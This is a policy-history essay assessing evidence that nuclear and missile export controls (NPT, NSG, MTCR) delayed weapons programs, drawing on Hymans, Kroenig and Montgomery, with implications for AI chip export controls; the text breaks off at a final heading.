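# Did Export Controls and Supplier Restraint Delay Nuclear and Missile Programs? The Evidence, and What It Implies for AI Chip Controls

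## What supply-side denial is and what it tries to withhold

Supply-side denial means refusing, restricting or attaching conditions to the sale of what a weapons program needs. Since the 1970s, states that make nuclear and missile equipment have used it against governments they suspected of wanting nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. It is hard to determine whether suppliers' refusals delayed the bomb or the missile, and by how much. The question has drawn new interest since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely in the hope of gaining time.

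Supply-side denial tries to limit a state's means of building weapons, while alliances, security guarantees and pledges of restraint address its motives. Chatelus, in *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, divides missile policy the same way. Export controls are on the supply side, and the demand side includes commitments like the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, in which states promise restraint over their own ballistic missiles. Much of the difficulty in judging denial arises because a government that has lost interest in the bomb can look much like one that cannot find a seller, since neither has a bomb.

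### What a program must obtain

A state building a nuclear arsenal needs fissile material, a working weapon, a way to deliver it, and people who know how to make all three.

Fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, has no substitute in a nuclear weapon. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes it as essential to every type of nuclear explosive, from the first fission bombs to thermonuclear weapons. In practice, this material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only a small share of the isotope (the variant of the element) that a weapon requires, and enrichment raises that share. To produce plutonium, operators irradiate uranium in a reactor and then reprocess the spent fuel rods, separating out the plutonium that has formed in them, as the Union of Concerned Scientists'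 *Fissile Materials Basics* explains.

Both routes also have lawful uses. Enrichment plants make fuel for power stations, and reprocessing plants can recover plutonium for reuse as fuel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons* notes that enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes a great deal of time and resources, but going on from there to weapons grade is relatively quick. A country with a peaceful enrichment plant can therefore usually produce enough material for a weapon if it decides to.

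The Carnegie Endowment (2001) calls fissile material the major technical barrier to building a nuclear weapon. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists similarly said in Live Science's *Why is it still so hard to make nuclear weapons?* that making enough material of sufficient purity "requires considerable industrial capacity." Design is less of an obstacle: according to the Endowment, most states could draw a blueprint for an early-generation bomb, and some American college students have produced plausible designs from unclassified information. Turning a blueprint into a reliable weapon still takes a technical team, special facilities and money.

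This is why denial concentrates on fissile material. Governments cannot withdraw physics that is already published, but an enrichment or reprocessing plant is a large industrial project that needs many specialized parts, and for much of the period few firms made those parts. A government with authority over such a firm can block a sale. Skill is harder to withhold, because scientists and engineers who train or work abroad take it home with them. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings.

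The means of delivery is usually a missile. Chatelus writes that no country has attempted a nuclear weapons program without a related ballistic missile program. That cannot be true of the 1940s, when aircraft carried the first bombs, but it fairly describes most of the programs that suppliers have since tried to slow. Missile technology also has civilian uses. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes the technology in a rocket that launches satellites as virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. A supplier who wants to help a space program and hinder a missile program will often find that both need the same goods.

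### The control regimes and what each covers

The export clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the oldest multilateral instrument of supply-side denial still in force. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other party gives up the right to nuclear weapons. Article III.2 (United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) commits each party not to provide fissionable material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect diversion to weapons.

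The clause allows a supplier to sell even an enrichment plant, as long as inspectors can track the material. Article IV weighs against restricting exports, since it affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how for it. Suppliers have had to work within that bargain ever since, and importing states have cited Article IV against them.

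The drafters left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They produced the "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards. In a paper for the 2026 treaty review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) sets out three conditions for selling a listed item to a state outside the treaty: the buyer must not divert the resulting material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on it, and must not pass the item on to another such state unless that state also accepts safeguards. The committee now has 39 members, and its rules have never been legally binding. According to an older history reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members also agreed to tell one another in confidence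 every April what they had exported or licensed to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device with the help of a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The test exposed the limits of the trigger list before the IAEA published it that September. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to trace what followed. In July 1974, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, discussed the idea of a new suppliers' meeting with his planning staff. American officials did not want to build on the Zangger Committee because it was tied to the NPT, which France, a major exporter, had not joined. Seven states (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London in 1975, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

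The group published its guidelines in 1978. They took over the trigger list, required assurances from the buyer's government, and called for restraint in selling nuclear technology, especially for enrichment and reprocessing. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* notes that members also agreed to apply their restrictions to all states, not only those outside the treaty. Washington, London and Ottawa most wanted members to sell only to states that put all of their nuclear facilities under safeguards (full-scope safeguards), but France refused. French diplomats had been uneasy from the start. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* reports their warning that an American proposal to restrict sensitive exports to unstable countries was on "dangerous ground." The group also did not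 cover dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used in a weapons program. Stewart judges that the NSG was an incomplete regime until the 1990s, and it went fourteen years without a full meeting.

The discovery of Iraq's secret program after the 1991 Gulf War led the suppliers to resume their joint work. In 1992 they made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales to non-nuclear-weapon states and drew up a second list, for dual-use items. They also agreed to notify one another whenever one of them refused a dual-use sale, so that the buyer could not simply try another country. The group's own account, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), explains that the earlier controls had not stopped a party to the treaty from buying uncontrolled dual-use goods and using them to build items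 on the trigger list. The suppliers thus acknowledge that their controls had a large gap for more than a decade, and any estimate of what denial achieved before 1992 has to allow for it. In 2004 they added a "catch-all" rule, under which a government can stop the export of an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapons program. By 2023 the group had 48 participating governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

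Missiles have had a separate export control regime since 1987. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* dates the first formal talks to 1983, an interim agreement to 1985 and the public announcement by seven Western governments to 16 April 1987. The regime's threshold is a missile that can carry 500 kilograms to a range of 300 kilometers, the founders' working definition of a nuclear-capable missile. Category I covers complete systems above that threshold and their main subsystems. Members observe a strong presumption of denial for these exports, whatever their stated purpose, and do not export factories for such systems at all. Category II covers less sensitive and dual-use parts, along with other missiles of that range regardless of payload, and members review those sales case by case. Since 1992 the regime has also covered delivery systems for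 chemical and biological weapons. It has 35 members, no secretariat and no means of enforcement, and its record in slowing missile programs is disputed.

Only governments can refuse a sale, not the NSG or the MTCR. They do so through national export controls, which make a company apply for a license before it ships a listed item. In Britain, the government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* explains that the export licensing office assesses applications for trigger-list items together with a nonproliferation unit in the energy department. A government can adopt stricter rules before the rest of the group does. Stewart notes that the United States wrote full-scope safeguards into its law in 1978, long before the NSG could agree on them. National rules can also lag behind the group's, and this kind of regime tends to be only as strict as the supplier most willing to sell.

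The United Nations Security Council did not require all states to control exports until 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state, whether or not it belongs to a suppliers' group, to maintain effective domestic controls over goods related to weapons of mass destruction. From 2006 the Council also barred sales of listed nuclear and missile goods to the North Korean and Iranian programs. These resolutions are legally binding, unlike the guidelines of the NSG and the MTCR.

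By their own account, which the IAEA circulated, suppliers have rarely refused exports. Few parties to the treaty have ever failed to get a listed item, they say, and nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. The suppliers have an interest in saying so, because countries outside the group have long called it a cartel of the haves. But if this account is even roughly right, the history of denial covers only a handful of determined programs, and generalizations from it rest on few cases.

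### Denial, coercive sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Governments that wanted to stop a nuclear program seldom relied on denial alone. They also imposed sanctions to change the other government's mind, sabotaged equipment, and in a few cases bombed facilities. Any of these measures can delay a program, so it is easy to attribute a delay to the wrong one.

Denial can succeed without changing the mind of the buyer's government, because it only has to stop or delay the goods. Coercive sanctions succeed only if that government changes its decision, so they often target things that play no technical part in building a bomb, such as oil revenue or access to banks. Sabotage secretly damages equipment the program already has. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Military strikes destroy facilities openly, as when Israel bombed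 Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

Denial is hardest to distinguish from sanctions in practice, because the same document can serve both purposes. The European Union's *Regulation 267/2012* (2012), which tightened measures against Iran, reproduced entries from the NSG's control list in an annex. A customs officer who stopped a shipment under that regulation both withheld a part from the enrichment program and added to the pressure on Tehran to negotiate. The two differ in how they are meant to work, but nobody can say how much of a single blocked shipment's effect came from denial and how much from pressure.

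The measures also reinforce one another. Sabotaging a centrifuge causes a longer delay when suppliers refuse to sell a replacement. The delays from each measure therefore can't simply be added together, and any estimate that attributes some years to export controls and others to sabotage rests on an assumption that historians can't verify. Iran is the extreme case. Over some two decades, its program faced export denial, UN and European sanctions, sabotage and the killing of scientists, and then Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025.

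### Prevention, delay or no effect

Denial may prevent a state from ever getting the weapon, delay the weapon, or have no effect because the buyer finds another seller, switches to a different technical route, or makes the item at home. The length of a delay is the time the program took under denial minus the time it would have taken without it.

Delay can turn into prevention. A program that denial has slowed by ten years may end in the ninth year of that delay because the government falls, an ally offers protection or the money runs out. Historians will then record that the state never got the bomb, although suppliers only delayed it until something else ended the program. Whether denial causes any delay can also change over time. Chatelus describes a typical path from imported technology and components toward self-sufficiency. He considers Pakistan and North Korea far along it, but holds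 that even they still hit bottlenecks where a supplier's refusal matters. On that view, denial is most effective early in a program and becomes less effective at different times for different components.

Supporters of controls on AI chips usually aim only to delay China, and tend to accept that it will eventually make or obtain comparable chips. They think a delay of a few years is still worthwhile because China would have less compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models) in the meantime, which would preserve an American lead and leave more time for safety research, defenses or diplomacy. For them to be right, refusing to sell must cause a delay, the delay must be long enough to use, and somebody must use it. The nuclear and missile record offers the most evidence on the first condition, because suppliers have refused sales for half a century and some of the programs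 they refused to supply can be studied from start to finish.

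## How a delay can be measured

If a program took eighteen years while suppliers refused to sell, and would have taken twelve had they sold freely, their refusal delayed it by six years. Historians can often establish how long a program took, at least roughly, but they can only estimate how long it would have taken otherwise (the counterfactual). Every figure for how long export controls delayed a bomb depends on such an estimate.

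*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the experiment that would settle the same problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A researcher would create a second world without the treaty and compare each country's outcome in the two worlds. The next best option would be to assign countries to the treaty at random, but governments decide for themselves whether to join. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such problems "fundamentally unidentified questions," and more data of the same sort would not resolve them.

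The counterfactual also has to be plausible. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, objects for this reason to asking when Iraq would have had a bomb if its program had continued undisturbed after 1991. This would require that Saddam Hussein had never invaded Kuwait and still had as much faith in his nuclear scientists as he had ten years earlier. Hymans wants counterfactuals that change as little as possible. A world without any export denial changes far too much, since suppliers who sold freely to one country would have sold to its rivals too. We can more easily ask what would have happened if one supplier had approved one sale that it refused, but the answer covers much less.

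Researchers cannot observe how a program would have gone without restrictions, so they estimate the delay in four ways. They compare programs from before and after a rule took effect, compare countries that suppliers treated differently, measure how long single steps within a program took, or consult the records and memories of people who worked in one.

### Before and after the export rules

The best-known before-and-after evidence is political scientist Jacques Hymans's timeline of seventeen nuclear weapons projects in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Each project starts when a country's leaders decide to pursue the bomb and ends when the government first tests a nuclear weapon successfully, fields untested weapons, or gives up.

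| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
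| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Unresolved at the time |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects from before 1970 succeeded, and Hymans's 2013 article puts their average time at about seven years. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, after about seventeen years on average. If building a bomb simply got easier as the science spread, one would expect the opposite.

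The timing is consistent with export controls having caused the slowdown, because suppliers agreed on their first trigger list in 1974 and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon afterwards. But the kind of country pursuing nuclear weapons changed in the same years. Most early projects were in developed countries, while most later ones were in developing countries, which had weaker institutions and more personal rule. Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to leaders who meddled in their scientists' work. Lack of money looks like a poor explanation, because the countries that succeeded had a lower average income per head at the start of their projects ($3,773 in 1990 international dollars) than those that failed ($5,520).

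Hymans also argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already clear. This is a good argument against crediting the formal regime with most of the slowdown. It is a weaker argument against crediting suppliers' refusals in general, because governments turned down buyers long before they had common rules for doing so. Kroenig (2009) recounts in *Importing the Bomb* that Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, and both refused. Suppliers therefore sometimes refused before the rules existed, and some were still very generous afterward. A before-and-after comparison is nearly impossible for the stricter rules of 1992, which were the first to cover dual-use goods, because only one project in the table, Syria's, began after them.

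The later average also rests on three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Leaving out South Africa would raise it to 23.5 years, and leaving out North Korea would lower it to 11.5. Some of the dates are disputed. Hymans dates Israel's first weapon to 1973, fifteen years after the project began, but Kroenig dates it to 1967, which would shorten the project to nine years. Hymans ends North Korea's project at its 2009 test because he regards the 2006 test as a failure. He leaves out Argentina, which an earlier dataset had listed as pursuing the bomb, because his own research found no weapons project there.

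Hymans admits that all such lists are "quite unreliable," though he finds the same trend in the other lists. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers seldom check whether their findings still hold with different dates.

### Comparing countries with hazard models

An average of successful projects leaves out the failures. In McClatchy News's *How difficult is building a nuclear weapon* (2025), Nicholas Miller, a professor of government at Dartmouth, said that states that acquired nuclear weapons took about ten years on average. That matches the ten successes in the table, but it excludes Libya, which tried for thirty-three years and failed. A researcher also can't simply enter thirty-three years as Libya's time to the bomb, because Libya never got one.

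Hazard models, which statisticians developed for problems like survival after an illness, handle these unfinished cases. Each observation is one country in one year, called a country-year, and the model estimates the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened already. An unfinished program contributes a country-year for each year it failed to produce a bomb, then drops out of the data.

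In Hymans's figures, the gap between early and later projects is wider when projects that have not succeeded are included. The early projects ran for a total of 53 years and produced seven successes, a rate of about 13 percent a year. The later ones, including six abandoned projects and Iran's, ran for 159 years and produced three, a rate of just under 2 percent a year. On this count, the later projects were about a seventh as likely to succeed in a given year, while the average durations of successful projects differ by a factor of only about two and a half.

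The calculation assumes that the projects governments abandoned had the same prospects as those they continued. That is doubtful for Yugoslavia's project, which made little progress. The assumption is also a problem for studying denial. If a government gives up because nobody will sell to it, the model records only that the country left the sample.

To compare groups of countries, researchers often use a version called the Cox proportional-hazards model:

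h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the yearly chance of acquisition after t years, h₀(t) is the baseline chance, x is 1 if the country has some feature and 0 if not, and β measures how much that feature matters. Dividing the chance for countries with the feature by the chance for those without it gives the hazard ratio, e^β. The baseline cancels out, so the researcher never has to specify it.

Converting a hazard ratio into years of delay requires knowing the baseline yearly chance of the event. If that chance stayed constant at 10 percent, the average wait would be ten years, and halving the chance would add ten more. At a constant 50 percent, halving the chance would add only two years.

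Kroenig used such a model to study sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, in 5,901 country-years. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, or about one per 650 observations. Most of the observations come from countries that were not trying to acquire them, and their low yearly chance of doing so may reflect a lack of interest. Kroenig therefore also ran the model on only the countries with weapons programs. This comes much closer to measuring speed, but it leaves 18 countries and 398 country-years.

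A dataset with more country-years still has few cases of states building a bomb, so a handful of coding decisions can change a result. It also still has selection effects, the distortions that arise because the cases a researcher observes are not a random sample. Suppliers choose whom to refuse, and the governments they fear most may also be the ones that try hardest. If suppliers mostly refuse those governments, denial will look useless even where it slowed them. If suppliers mostly help friendly, capable states, the programs that received no help will look slow partly because they were less capable to begin with. Some governments may also have never started a program because they expected trouble from suppliers, a possibility that Miller has studied. Programs that never started have no timeline to measure, so the record overrepresents states that denial could not discourage.

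Researchers try to reduce the problem by matching, or comparing cases that look alike except for the feature under study. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied this method to the Non-Proliferation Treaty by pairing country-years with a similar estimated likelihood of treaty membership, one inside the treaty and one outside. According to CSIS, they put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. The essay describes this as the most credible statistical answer so far. Still, researchers can match cases only on what they can measure, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. The figures also measure whether states seek weapons, so a treaty could halve the yearly chance without slowing any program that went ahead.

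There is a more general reason to distrust the models. Bell (2016), in *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, tested how well 31 variables from the statistical literature explain and predict the spread of nuclear weapons. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, describe his three methods:

- Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect alongside many different combinations of other variables, to see whether the effect survives.
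- Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and then uses it to predict the rest.
- Random forests divide the data again and again in search of complicated patterns that an ordinary regression would miss.

Bell found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and that existing models did little better than an extremely simple one. Bell leaves open whether the variables have an effect, since a cause may work indirectly or researchers may have measured it badly.

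Solingen and Malnight largely agree and give an example of bad measurement. Researchers often use trade as a share of the economy to stand for a government's commitment to the world economy. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. (Solingen has a stake here, since her own theory turns on that commitment and Bell's 31 variables did not include it.)

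Bell mainly tested predictions of who proliferates, not how many years it takes, so the test does not refute any particular estimate of delay. But a statistical estimate of delay relies on predicting what would have happened under different conditions, which nobody can observe, and these models predicted poorly even where Bell could check them. Part of the reason may be that the causes of proliferation changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes had shifted. A model that pools data from the 1950s and the 1990s may therefore not describe either decade well.

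### Timing single steps

Some researchers time one part of a program, such as building an enrichment plant, rather than the whole. A refused sale usually affects a particular step, so its effect should be easier to see there. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, compiled such durations in 2005, and *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) reproduces the results. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven reached significant production, after an average of 14 years. Of 19 that took an interest in reprocessing, 13 reached significant production, after an average of 10 years.

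Sagan objects that these averages mix industrial states with poorer ones, and early developers with later ones that faced stricter export controls. This is a serious flaw when measuring the effect of export denial, because the averages already include any delay the controls caused, so a program that took the average time may still have been delayed by years.

Engineering estimates avoid that problem by adding up the tasks a project requires. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a country with a reactor but no separated fissile material could build a bomb in four years, and a country starting from nothing in six or more. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks and estimated that they would take about 338 weeks, or six and a half years, at a normal pace. These figures are probably the closest we have to the missing counterfactual. But as Sagan points out, both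 teams worked from American experience and assumed a competent organization. Pakistan took eighteen years, over eleven more than Harney's estimate, and the extra time reflects bad management, shortages and political hesitation as well as anything suppliers did.

The delay also depends on how much of a hurry the government was in. Harney's team estimated 260 weeks for a crash program, so urgency alone saved a year and a half. Real governments differed more than that, from those that built the bomb in wartime to those slowly acquiring an option they might never use. In Egypt, Gamal Abdel Nasser gave the nuclear program a low priority partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. A refused sale may not delay a program like that at all.

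Even when a country is hurrying to build a bomb, a delay to one step may not delay the bomb. Wohlstetter's team assumed that a country would design and build its weapon while its reprocessing plant was being built. If the plant takes four years and the weapon takes one, an export refusal that adds two years to the work on the weapon does not delay the bomb. A historian who finds that engineers waited two years for a part must also show that everything else would have been ready before concluding that the wait delayed the bomb.

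### Records and testimony

Usually only the people inside a program can say what they were waiting for. Their letters, reports and later interviews can show that a particular refusal left a particular workshop idle, which no statistical model can do. But insiders also had reasons to distort the truth. Sagan writes that under Saddam Hussein, laboratory officials and military commanders exaggerated their progress out of fear. An engineer looking back might blame a foreign embargo for his own mistakes, or boast that the embargo never mattered.

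A researcher can misread even an honest internal document by overlooking what the government planned to build. Outside observers often claim that Japan could make nuclear weapons within six months to a year. According to Sagan, an internal Japanese study reportedly estimated three to five years, but that included time for a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. The gap between the two estimates doesn't measure the effect of export controls, because the outside observers assumed a much simpler weapon.

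## Sensitive nuclear assistance and the speed of acquisition

If suppliers can slow a program by refusing to sell, they should also be able to speed one up by helping. Help leaves better evidence than refusal, because historians can date a foreign-built plant but can only guess at what a refused sale would have led to. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig used such evidence to argue that states receiving sensitive nuclear assistance are several times as likely as other states to acquire the bomb. Alexander Montgomery, also a political scientist, replied that help often failed to speed programs up and sometimes slowed them down.

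### How help could save time

Kroenig gives four reasons why sensitive nuclear assistance helps states acquire nuclear weapons. First, a supplier can hand over proven designs. Governments keep many designs for enrichment plants and weapons secret, so a state without help has to develop its own. Second, the supplier's engineers can reduce trial and error by building a plant, running it at first and passing on their tacit knowledge, as Chinese technicians did in Pakistan in the 1980s. Third, importing technology can cost less than developing it all at home, and some suppliers with strategic reasons to help have charged little or nothing. Fourth, a faster program spends less time exposed to foreign pressure, and other governments may have few ways left to stop it by the time they discover it.

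French help to Israel fits most of this account. In 1958 Israel's nuclear program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. By 1965 France had built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists in France and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but had few options left by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the program had come.

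The Soviet Union helped China for a much shorter time, from 1958 to 1960. It trained Chinese technicians and "loaned" China key components for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and reprocessing plants at Jiuquan. It helped partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted China to be able to deter one. China tested its first bomb in 1964, four years after the help ended.

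Israel's program was so small in 1958 that French help almost certainly saved it years. How much time outside help saved China is harder to judge, because its own engineers had to finish the work after 1960.

### Kroenig's estimate

Kroenig tested the argument with his hazard model. Of the nine countries in his data that acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. He counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. He left out missiles and bombers, along with peaceful help such as research and power reactors. That gave him twelve recipients:

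| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
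| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None by 2000 |

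Kroenig counts a country as helped in every year after it first receives any sensitive assistance, even if the supplier has stopped. He also ignores how much assistance the country received, so France's help with reprocessing in Japan counts the same as its much broader help to Israel.

His main model controls for income, industry, military rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. The coefficient for assistance is 2.093, which gives a hazard ratio of e^2.093, or about 8.11. In any given year, a country that had received help was about 8.1 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as an otherwise similar country that had not, an increase of 711 percent.

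Kroenig also made other comparisons. The 95 percent confidence intervals in the last column, derived from his standard errors, give a rough range for the true ratio.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Increase in risk | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, no controls | 3.323 | 27.7 | 2,674% | 4.3 to 179 |
| All countries, with controls | 2.093 | 8.1 | 711% | 2.3 to 28 |
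| 18 countries with weapons programs | 1.478 | 4.4 | 338% | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1,183% | 1.7 to 96 |

(Kroenig gives the increase in the matched sample as more than 1,200 percent, slightly above what his coefficient implies.)

The ratio falls from nearly 28 to about 8 once Kroenig allows for other differences between countries, so much of the raw gap came from differences between the countries that got help and those that didn't. Industry had a larger effect than assistance. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as countries below that threshold. The comparison among the 18 countries with weapons programs, which comes closest to measuring speed, gives the smallest of the four ratios, and its interval nearly reaches 1.

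### Weaknesses in the estimate

All of these figures depend on China, Israel and Pakistan. The result held when Kroenig dropped any one of them, but it was no longer statistically significant when he dropped any two. Dropping two leaves only one country that received help and went on to build the bomb, so he does not find this surprising. But reclassifying two of the three could therefore overturn the finding.

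Nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000. This is limited evidence against Kroenig's argument, because some of them may not have wanted one and others had little time to build one. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, puts Japan among the countries that explored nuclear weapons but lacked a clear motive to go further. Libya and North Korea first received help only three years before the data end. Iraq and Brazil are stronger evidence against Kroenig, since Hymans lists weapons projects in both and neither succeeded. Egypt also fits his argument poorly. He presents it as a country that never got the bomb because suppliers turned it down, yet his own list has France helping it with reprocessing from 1980.

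Suppliers also chose whom to help. About 75 percent of the country-years with assistance came from countries above the industrial threshold, compared with 23 percent of those without. Countries with at least one long-standing rival accounted for 76 percent of the country-years with assistance and 27 percent of those without. These gaps nearly disappear in Kroenig's matched sample, and the estimated effect of assistance is larger. But Kroenig could not match countries on how badly their governments wanted the bomb or how good their scientists were, because he had no measure of either.

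Kroenig's own research on suppliers makes it a serious concern that recipients might have succeeded without help. In his 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*, he argues that governments are more likely to supply sensitive technology when doing so would constrain an enemy. A buyer that shares a dangerous enemy with its supplier probably wants the bomb more than most states do, and might have pressed on anyway. But in an article with the same title, Kroenig found that the supplier's own strategic position mattered most in these decisions. This helps his case a little, because it suggests that suppliers were not simply backing the programs most likely to succeed.

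Even if the hazard ratio is right, the number of years saved depends on a program's yearly chance of success without help. At the ratio of 4.4 for countries with weapons programs, help would save an average of nearly eight years if that chance were a constant 10 percent, and almost thirty-nine if it were a constant 2 percent. Real programs don't have a constant chance of success, since almost none could succeed in their first year or two, however much help they got.

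### Montgomery's reply

Montgomery wrote "Stop Helping Me," a chapter in a 2013 book on the expected revival of nuclear power. According to the Strategic Studies Quarterly review *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, he found that states that acquired nuclear weapons without assistance did so faster than those that received it. Hymans's timeline shows the same pattern. China, Israel and Pakistan, which received assistance, took 9, 15 and 18 years, an average of 14. The six countries that Kroenig counts as succeeding without help (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, India and South Africa) took a little under six years on average.

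Montgomery thinks foreign help can keep a country from developing the tacit knowledge it needs. A supplier can ship machines and blueprints, but the buyer still has to learn why the designers chose one material or dimension over another. Imported designs may also require factories, materials and engineers that the buyer lacks. If the technology is more complex than what the buyer would have developed alone, the buyer's engineers make more mistakes and have more trouble finding them. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge design from stolen European plans, while countries developing simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

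Montgomery also argues that the governments that seek help are often the least able to use it. Drawing on Kroenig's book, he counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive technology between 1958 and 2002 and says they had limited success. In a project summary in the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery*, he adds that every later program took longer than the Manhattan Project, and he blames the difficulty of transferring nuclear technology between settings. The longer timelines are weak evidence of that difficulty, since few later programs had comparable resources or urgency.

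The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects to counting the Soviet, British and French programs as unaided, because all three drew on the wartime Allied project through participation or espionage. Moving them to the helped group would cut that group's average from 14 years to under 10. The same objection applies to Kroenig, who counts only three of the nine nuclear states as helped in his 2009 study but says in *Exporting the Bomb* that nearly every nuclear-armed country received substantial help at some point.

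Comparing only successful programs also introduces a selection effect. If only strong countries can build a bomb alone, the unaided successes will be quick. Help may allow weaker countries to finish programs they would otherwise have abandoned, but they will still tend to finish late. Aided programs can therefore take longer on average even if help sped up every one of them. Kroenig's model includes failed programs, so his finding and Montgomery's could both be correct.

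In a rough count, whether help appears to speed acquisition depends on which countries are compared. Hymans's seventeen projects ran for 212 years in total. Using Kroenig's dates for when each country first received help, the 100 years after help began produced four bombs, or 4 percent a year, and the 112 years without help produced six, or 5.4 percent a year. But the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France account for four of the six unaided successes. Without those countries, the unaided projects produced two bombs in 93 years, or 2.2 percent a year, which is just over half the rate with help.

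Even that difference depends heavily on North Korea. Its first test used plutonium, and Montgomery concludes that the enrichment technology it had imported from Pakistan did not materially speed it up. Counting North Korea as unaided throughout changes the rates to 3.4 percent with help and 2.9 percent without, a negligible difference with so few cases. Unlike Kroenig's model, this count doesn't adjust for industry or rivalry, so it can't refute his estimate, but it shows how easily the result can change.

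### The value of refusing help

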